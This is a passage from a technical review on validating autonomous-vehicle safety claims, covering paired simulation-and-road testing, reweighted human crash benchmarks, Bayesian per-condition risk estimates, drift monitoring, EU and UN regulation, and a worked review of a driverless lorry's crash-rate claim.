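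Two equal failure rates can also hide quite different failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A paired test avoids both problems. The evaluator runs the same $n$ scenarios in simulation and in reality, with the same software, road layout, speeds and behaviour of other agents, and then runs $N$ further scenarios in simulation only. Let $s$ be 1 if the simulated run fails and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be the same for the real run. The corrected estimate is

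$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(r_j - s_j)$$

The first term is the ordinary simulated estimate, and the second is the simulator's average error in the paired scenarios.

Suppose 500 pairs give the following results, again for near misses.

| | Near miss in simulation | No near miss in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss on the road | 10 | 7 |
| No near miss on the road | 3 | 480 |

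The simulator produces 13 near misses in the 500 scenarios where road tests produce 17, so the correction is 4/500, or 0.8 percentage points. If 50,000 further simulated runs give a near-miss rate of 2.6 per cent, the corrected estimate is 3.4 per cent. Its standard error is 0.64 points, compared with 0.81 for the 500 road tests. Matching that precision with road tests alone would take about 810 scenarios.

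This gain depends on simulated and road runs failing in the same scenarios. If the 13 simulated near misses had all occurred in scenarios that went well on the road, the standard error would be 1.1 points, larger than with the road data alone. The usual remedy is to multiply every simulated result by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen using the paired runs. When simulated results are uncorrelated with road results, the factor is about zero and the estimate uses only the road data.

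The pairs and the additional runs must come from the same scenario distribution. If an evaluator records the pairs in ordinary traffic but draws the 50,000 runs from a generator that produces too few short gaps, the formula corrects errors in the simulated car's responses but not the shortage of short gaps.

Paired tests are also of little use for rare failures. If 500 pairs contain no crashes, the estimated correction is zero, but the simulator could still miss real crashes in up to 0.6 per cent of scenarios, or 6,000 in a million. That limit is far too high to support a predicted crash probability of 20 in a million. Each pair gives more information if the evaluator compares a continuous result, such as the smallest distance between the vehicles. This shows whether the simulated car brakes as late as the real one, but estimating a crash rate from it still requires an assumption.

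### Where and when the system operates

The failure rate in real operation is also an average over the conditions that the system met. Suppose human drivers in a city have 4 crashes per million miles in the centre and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20 per cent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that does 60 per cent of its driving in the centre has 2.0 crashes per million miles, which is 25 per cent higher than the human average. But human drivers who also did 60 per cent of their driving in the centre would average 2.8, so the fleet's crash rate is 29 per cent lower than theirs for the same mix of driving.

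Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, made this adjustment for Waymo, where they work. They divided three American counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each from public records of crashes and traffic. They then averaged these rates using the fleet's mileage as weights:

$$\text{benchmark} = \frac{\sum_s m_s\,\lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}$$

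where $m_s$ is the distance the fleet drove in cell $s$ and $\lambda_s$ is the human crash rate there. As Chen and colleagues show, this is equivalent to weighting each human crash by the fleet's share of driving in that cell divided by the human share. That ratio is a likelihood ratio, so the method reweights human crashes in the same way that an evaluator reweights stored simulation runs.

By June 2024, the fleet had driven 21.9 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the change in the human benchmark, which depends on the severity of the crashes counted.

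| County | Adjustment | Change in the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Location | 10% to 47% higher |
| Maricopa (Phoenix) | Location | 12% to 20% higher |
| Los Angeles | Location | 7% lower to 34% higher |
| San Francisco | Time of day | 2% lower to 16% higher |

The benchmark rose in most cases because the fleet drove more in dense commercial areas, where people crash more often. There were too few fatal crashes to show a clear change. Chen and colleagues could adjust for time of day only in San Francisco, using traffic estimates from 2016, and could not adjust for location and time together.

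*Do time of day and day of week matter*, another Waymo study, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, later used commercial traffic data for four counties to adjust the human benchmark for where and when the fleet drove. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends were 2.7 to 6.2 times the overall average. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as the fleet would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Over 127 million miles to September 2025, the fleet's rate of crashes with any injury was 82 per cent below the adjusted benchmark, with a 95 per cent interval of 77 to 88 per cent. Without the adjustment, the reduction would have been between about 69 and 75 per cent.

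Waymo (2026) converts the result into an estimated 359 injury crashes avoided, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. More than half of the estimated benefit comes from those hours, so a fleet that drove only in the daytime would probably avoid far fewer crashes per mile.

Differences between cities can be even larger. The trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, in Waymo's research, drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. So a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city.

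The result also depends on which outcome is compared. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's crash rate was 80 per cent below the human rate for crashes with a reported injury but only 55 per cent below it for crashes reported to the police. Such comparisons also depend on how many minor human crashes go unreported. Chen and colleagues adjusted their injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32 per cent of crashes that go unreported.

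An evaluator can use the same formula to check a simulated prediction by replacing the human rates $\lambda_s$ with the simulated failure rates. For car A in the invented example at the start, which drove 5 per cent of its distance at junctions, the prediction was 3.45 failures per million kilometres. Suppose the fleet has 11 per million, about three times the prediction. If the logs show that 20 per cent of the distance was at junctions, the reweighted prediction is 10.8, so the simulated failure rates were about right and only the assumed mix was wrong.

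### A failure rate for each condition

Popov uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief about the accident rate and revises it with each mile driven. The usual version assumes one accident rate for all miles, so every mile without an accident makes the car look safer, whether on an empty motorway or in a crowded city centre. Popov's alternative gives each operating condition its own accident rate and also treats the share of driving in each condition as uncertain.

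After $N_i$ miles and $r_i$ accidents in condition $i$, the expected share $\hat\pi_i$ and accident rate $\hat\theta_i$ are

$$\hat\pi_i = \frac{a_i + N_i}{\sum_j (a_j + N_j)}, \qquad \hat\theta_i = \frac{\alpha_i + r_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i + N_i}$$

The shares follow the same rule that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used to measure representativeness. The prior belief about the shares is equivalent to observing $a_i$ miles in condition $i$, and the prior belief about the accident rate is equivalent to observing $\alpha_i$ accidents in $\alpha_i+\beta_i$ miles. The expected overall accident rate is the sum of $\hat\pi_i\hat\theta_i$ over all conditions.

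In Popov's invented example, five identical cars each drive 100 miles and have no accidents. The example assumes accident rates far higher than real ones to keep the numbers simple.

| Condition | Expected share before | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Miles driven | Expected share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 | 127 | 22.8% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5 | 123 | 22.2% | 2.2 |
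| 3 | 40% | 1.3 | 109 | 24.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.0 | 76 | 17.7% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 65 | 12.5% | 2.1 |

The accident rate falls in every condition, but the expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles because the cars did a quarter of their driving in condition 1, the most dangerous, and the assessor had expected a tenth. Popov reports that the probability of an overall rate of at most 2 per 1,000 miles was 0.41 before the drive. The 500 accident-free miles raised it to 0.56 in the single-rate model but lowered it to 0.36 in the model with separate conditions.

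Popov also tried conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a few prior beliefs from the assessor and assumes the least favourable prior consistent with them. It gave 0.54 on the same data, a less cautious result than that of the model with separate conditions. It accounts conservatively for uncertainty about a single rate but not for changes in the mix of conditions.

The pessimism in this example comes entirely from the changed shares. If they had stayed at their prior values, the expected rate would have fallen to 1.95. The shares moved so far because the assessor's prior belief about them had the weight of only 100 miles of evidence. With a weight of 10,000 miles, the same drive would have lowered the expected rate to 1.98.

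The result therefore depends on whether the 500 miles represent future use. If engineers sent the cars into difficult conditions, the drive provides evidence about the accident rates there but not about how often customers will meet those conditions. With this model, an evaluator can use all miles to update the accident rates but only miles from ordinary service to update the share of driving in each condition.

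Popov also assumes that experience in one condition gives no information about the others. The single-rate model does the opposite and counts every mile as if the car had driven it in all conditions at once. Real cars probably lie between these extremes, since a brake fault matters in every condition but a camera that fails in low sun does not. Popov identifies dependence between conditions as a problem for future work.

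Zhao, Popov and colleagues extend the argument from miles to scenarios. If a developer reports only that the car passed tests in every scenario type, nobody can calculate $P_{\text{fail}}$ or an expected number of crashes, because the report leaves out each type's share in operation. They think scenario-based testing needs the same statistical treatment that researchers have mostly applied to road miles.

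They also show that testing by scenario type does not always remove more risk than testing at random. Suppose a car has one fault that causes 100 failures per million scenarios. The developer runs 10,000 tests, either drawn at random from the operational distribution or divided equally among 50 scenario types, and fixes the fault if it appears. The random tests miss it 37 per cent of the time, which leaves an average of 37 failures per million.

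- If the fault affects a type that makes up 0.1 per cent of operation and fails in one in ten of those scenarios, the 200 tests of that type will almost certainly find it.
- If the fault affects a type that makes up 20 per cent of operation and fails in one in 2,000 of those scenarios, the 200 tests miss it 90 per cent of the time. An average of 90 failures per million remains.

Both papers show that ignoring the mix of conditions can mislead an evaluator, but because their numbers are invented, they don't show how large the effect is for any car on the road.

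### Noticing that the assumptions have lapsed

A prediction that matched operation at release can become wrong when the system enters a new city or traffic changes. Waiting for extra crashes is a slow way to detect this. Suppose car A's share of junction driving rises from 5 to 12 per cent, so that its failure rate doubles from 3.45 to 6.9 per million kilometres. In a fleet that drives 100,000 kilometres a week, the expected number of failures after 20 weeks would be 14 instead of 7, a difference that chance could still partly explain. The evaluator could measure the new junction share from the first week's position logs and recompute the risk immediately.

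Developers can also monitor for individual inputs unlike those the model learned from. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review methods for doing this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, and point out that such an input can still lie inside the operational design domain. For a European car, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, but the model may not have learned to recognise it. A check on location and weather would catch neither sign, so the car also needs a detector that works on the images. When the detector flags an image, the car can slow down or stop, and the developer can add the recording to the data for the next scenario distribution.

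Such a detector would miss the change in junction driving, because each junction looks familiar on its own. The developer therefore has to track how often familiar conditions occur as well as look for unfamiliar ones.

#### Adjusting the safety margin to a measured condition

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a measured condition while the vehicle is moving. Their planner predicts the paths of other road users and keeps clear of a zone around each prediction. It sizes the zones by conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a margin with a guaranteed success rate. In its simplest form, the planner takes the largest prediction error from each of 99 recorded runs and uses the 90th smallest of these as the margin. The largest error in a new run from the same distribution then has at least a 90 per cent chance of staying within the margin.

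The guarantee no longer holds if the other road users start behaving differently. Rahaman and colleagues assume that some observable quantity, such as traffic density, changes with road users' behavior. They train a diffusion model to generate the prediction errors typical of each value of this quantity. During operation, the vehicle measures the current value, generates matching errors, and computes a new margin from them. Because the generated errors may be slightly wrong, the planner adds an allowance for every error distribution within a stated distance, as in an ambiguity set.

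The experiment used a simple simulator with a two-lane corridor, one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles. The measured quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The obstacles' paths shifted progressively across ten settings. Five settings were used to train the diffusion model and all ten were used for testing, with a target of 90 per cent.

| Source of the margin | Result when the vehicle planned only once, at the start |
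|---|---|
| Errors from one original setting | Frequent safety violations |
| Generated errors for the measured condition | Some violations |
| Generated errors plus the allowance | Near-perfect safety, 90% target met in all ten settings |

When the vehicle replanned at every step, it had fewer collisions even with a poor margin, because it could react to what the obstacles actually did. An evaluator should therefore not judge a margin by collisions alone, since replanning can hide that the margin has stopped working.

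These results come from small shifts in a simulator, and the five unseen settings lay among or right next to the training settings. For a condition with no data, Rahaman and colleagues estimate the allowance from the nearest conditions they have seen, which gives little protection against something quite new. The method also fails if the chosen quantity does not capture the real cause, for example if drivers become more aggressive while traffic density stays the same. Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step, but generating the errors raised the total to as much as half a second. The simulated vehicle planned every eighth of a second, so the full calculation would have been too slow to run in real time on that computer.

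#### Revising the estimate

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely a safety guarantee is to still apply when a system moves to a new environment. They describe the errors of its vision system by ranges of probabilities instead of single values, and the guarantee is the lowest chance of a safe run across those ranges. They then use data from the new environment to calculate the probability that the true error rates there lie inside the ranges.

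For example, suppose the guarantee that at least 95 per cent of runs are safe holds if the car misses between 3 and 6 per cent of pedestrians at 30 metres. In a new city, the car misses 20 of the first 400 pedestrians, or 5 per cent. With no other prior information, the probability that the true miss rate lies in that range is about three quarters. If the car is still missing 5 per cent after 4,000 pedestrians, the probability is over 99 per cent. The evaluator reports both the 95 per cent guarantee and the probability that it applies in the new city. Peper and colleagues tried the method only on two small simulated problems, a waypoint-following task and a car climbing a hill. A real perception system would need ranges for many more conditions.

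Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, suggests revising the estimate separately for each vehicle. The revision combines the vehicle's own mix of conditions with the accident rate in each condition across the whole fleet, since a single car could not measure those rates. Suppose a fleet of type A cars does 5 per cent of its driving at junctions, but one car works in a city centre and does 40 per cent there. The fleet's estimate is 3.45 failures per million kilometres, while that car's is 20.6. The manufacturer could restrict or recall the few cars in such conditions and leave the others in service.

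To do this, the manufacturer has to record the distance driven in each condition as well as the accidents. Popov looked for real data to demonstrate the method, but the accident databases he examined from the United States, Britain and Germany were not detailed enough.

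## Reviewing a safety claim that rests on simulated scenarios

An assessor usually has to decide whether to accept a safety claim before the vehicle has driven far enough to test the developer's risk estimate, so the decision depends on how the developer produced that estimate. Current rules let the assessor ask a lot about the simulator but less about the scenario distribution.

### The European Union's regulation

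National authorities in the European Union approve driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a set area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", meaning no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which at 80 kilometres per hour is one death per 800 million kilometres.

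Manufacturers have to compare the car with human drivers both overall and for each safety-relevant type of scenario. The second comparison makes the result less dependent on the assumed mix. Suppose human drivers fail 3 times per million kilometres on motorways and 30 times at junctions. With 5 per cent of the distance at junctions, they average 4.35, so car A from the first section passes the overall comparison with 3.45. It fails the second because its rate at junctions is 50. A car that does at least as well as human drivers in every type of scenario also does so under any mix of those types. However, a shift within a type, such as shorter gaps among cut-ins, can still reverse the result.

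For some manoeuvres, the regulation avoids probabilities altogether. When a visible vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a crash if the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ the car's deceleration (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), $\rho$ the 0.1 seconds before braking starts and $\tau$ the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.08 seconds, or a gap of 10.8 metres. The simple braking controller from the first section needed 11.25 metres and would not pass. An authority can check this on a test track without knowing how often drivers leave such gaps, but a pass gives no crash rate.

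For the scenarios that a manufacturer generates itself, the regulation asks for all three kinds of evidence that an assessor would want:

- On representativeness, the manufacturer must support its assumptions with evidence such as recording campaigns, accident research and studies of real driving. The values used in critical scenarios should not stop at those already in databases.
- On the simulator, the manufacturer must compare simulated results with physical tests, justify the tolerance between them and state where the simulator is valid. Simulation cannot replace the required physical tests.
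- On sensitivity, the manufacturer must vary the simulation's parameters to find the most influential ones. It must also carry the uncertainty in data, parameters and model structure through to the results, and add safety margins to match.

The sensitivity requirements are part of the rules on simulator credibility. An assessor can reasonably apply them to the scenario generator, because those rules count road users' interactions as part of the simulated environment. But the regulation doesn't expressly require manufacturers to recompute the risk with different scenario frequencies, and it doesn't limit how much the result may change. The clause on model structure is probably the most useful to cite, since it suggests comparing different modelling approaches whenever possible. Such a comparison would reveal disagreements like the fortyfold difference between the two fits to the German motorway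 cut-ins.

After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on whether the vehicle's record is consistent with its earlier assessment. The reports give occurrences per hour or kilometre, so an authority should request the distance driven in each condition as supporting data if it wants to tell whether the assessment got the failure rate or the mix of conditions wrong.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It added requirements and test scenarios for automated parking, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. It left the rules on simulation unchanged.

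### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework consists of Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which gives countries a basis for national rules, and UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 is still pending. A United Nations notice (2026) explains that it counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months, so adoption would come in late January 2027 at the earliest.

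Both rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation also requires virtual, track and road tests, a safety management system, and monitoring after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft set no single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules relied more on these processes than on strict pass/fail criteria.

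A proposed amendment from two weeks before the vote, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. GlobalAutoRegs also lists guidance on evidence and on the structure of the safety case for the forum's November session. Assessors working under these rules will have to judge the argument for the scenario distribution on its merits, because no numerical limit will decide whether that argument is sound.

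### Voluntary standards and aviation

Developers also cite voluntary standards. The European regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. A developer who follows ISO 21448 has to argue that the hazardous scenarios nobody has yet identified are rare enough, which is a claim about the scenario distribution. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO 34502, a framework for scenario-based testing, as emphasising categories of risk tied to perception, planning and control. UL 4600, an American standard, asks for a safety case and leaves most of the choice of method to the developer. None of the three sets a limit on how much a risk estimate may change when the scenario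 frequencies change, so an assessor should ask for an analysis of that change as well as the certificate.

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to show that the data for a learned component are complete and representative of its operating conditions. An assessor can ask for the same evidence about a test distribution.

### The SUNRISE framework

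The European research project SUNRISE developed a Safety Assurance Framework to organise this evidence, based on a test method the UN body had proposed. Evaluators create scenarios, allocate them to tests, run them, evaluate the results, decide whether the system is safe enough and then monitor it in service. De Gelder and colleagues sort the measures used in this process into six types: completeness, coverage, criticality, diversity, exposure and complexity.

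The scenario distribution affects the risk estimate through exposure. A set of tests can score well on the other five and still give a badly wrong risk estimate. For example, it might cover every combination of weather and road type, with hard and varied cases in each, but make snow as common as sunshine. De Gelder and colleagues point out that measures of criticality do not by themselves establish a system's overall safety, and they list combining and validating the measures as open problems.

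In this framework, a scenario description is complete if it contains every relevant detail. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of the colour of the car ahead, which belongs in the description only if the system's response depends on it. Nobody can list all such details in advance for a learned camera system, so an assessor should treat a claim of completeness with caution.

### The assessor's questions, applied to one claim

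Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless lorry on a motorway route between two depots, and claims fewer than one crash per million kilometres. The lorry's simulated rate is 0.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.55 to 0.65. The company's engineers recorded 10,000 kilometres of driving that contained 1,000 closing cut-ins, and fitted an exponential distribution to the reciprocal of the time to collision, with a mean of 0.0832 per second. The lorry crashes whenever the time to collision is below 1 second, which gives 6 crashes per million cut-ins. It meets 100,000 cut-ins per million kilometres, so the rate is 0.6 crashes per million kilometres.

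The assessor first needs to know what counts as a crash. At 80 kilometres per hour, one crash per million kilometres is 800 times the indicative European figure for deaths, so the lorry would meet that figure only if no more than one crash in 800 killed someone. The European regulation lets the manufacturer keep its detailed safety analysis in-house but makes it open the material to inspection, so the assessor can then ask six questions:

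1. Where do the data come from? The company made all its recordings on weekday mornings in June, but the lorry will run day and night throughout the year. The assessor should ask the same about sensor errors. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, fitted their model of these errors to simulator runs, which suits a search for failures but gives no evidence about how often real sensors err.
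2. Which scenarios does the generator exclude? This one produces only cut-ins. The recordings contain no obstacles lying in the lane, but 10,000 kilometres without one still allow up to 300 per million kilometres. The claim leaves room for 0.4 more crashes, so the lorry could hit no more than one such obstacle in 750.
3. Does the interval include input uncertainty? The company's interval reflects only simulation error. With 1,000 recorded cut-ins, the fitted mean has a standard error of about 3 per cent, and a bootstrap would give an interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.2. The upper end is above the claimed limit. If the estimate stayed at 0.6, about 2,000 recorded cut-ins would bring it down to 1.
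4. Which alternatives did the company try? Any plausible change that raises the risk by two thirds breaks the claim. One cut-in every 6 kilometres instead of every 10 would do it, and the evening rush hour might bring that many. So could a heavier-tailed distribution that fits the recordings equally well.
5. What is the worst case, and over what radius? The claim survives if real times to collision are at most 0.044 seconds shorter than the modelled ones. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that is 44 centimetres of gap, which may be less than the recording equipment's own error.
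6. What does the observed record show? The lorry has driven 50,000 kilometres with a safety driver and has not crashed. That rules out only rates above 60 crashes per million kilometres.

The fifth question needs care, because almost any claim about rare crashes fails when tested against the worst distribution within some divergence of the assumed one. This claim would hold only for a chi-square radius below 0.0000027. With 32 categories of cut-in, the company would need about 17 million recordings to show that the real distribution is that close to the assumed one. The assessor should therefore ask for a radius in seconds or metres, which the company can compare with measurements.

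The table shows what the assessor should do if the company cannot answer.

| Missing answer | Does it justify rejecting the claim? |
|---|---|
| Source of the data | Yes. Nobody can check any of the later figures without it. |
| Excluded scenarios | Yes, unless the company narrows the operational design domain so that they cannot occur. |
| Interval with input uncertainty | Yes, because the estimate is close to the limit. |
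| Alternatives tried | Yes, for the same reason. If the estimate were 0.01, the assessor could first ask for more analysis. |
| Worst case and radius | Not alone, if the company has tested realistic alternatives. |
| Observed record | Not before the lorry enters service, but yes if the company has logs and withholds them. |

The company could repair much of its case with the pilot drive that it presented as a crash-free record. Those 50,000 kilometres should contain about 5,000 cut-ins, which show how people drive around this lorry. Refitting the model to these cut-ins would narrow the interval to about 0.4 to 0.8, below the claimed limit, if the fitted mean and the frequency of cut-ins stayed the same. To answer the first question, the drive would also have to include nights, winter and rush hours. It would help less with obstacles in the lane. Even if the lorry met none, there could still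 be up to 60 per million kilometres, so the company would have to show on a test track that the lorry hits fewer than one in 150 obstacles.
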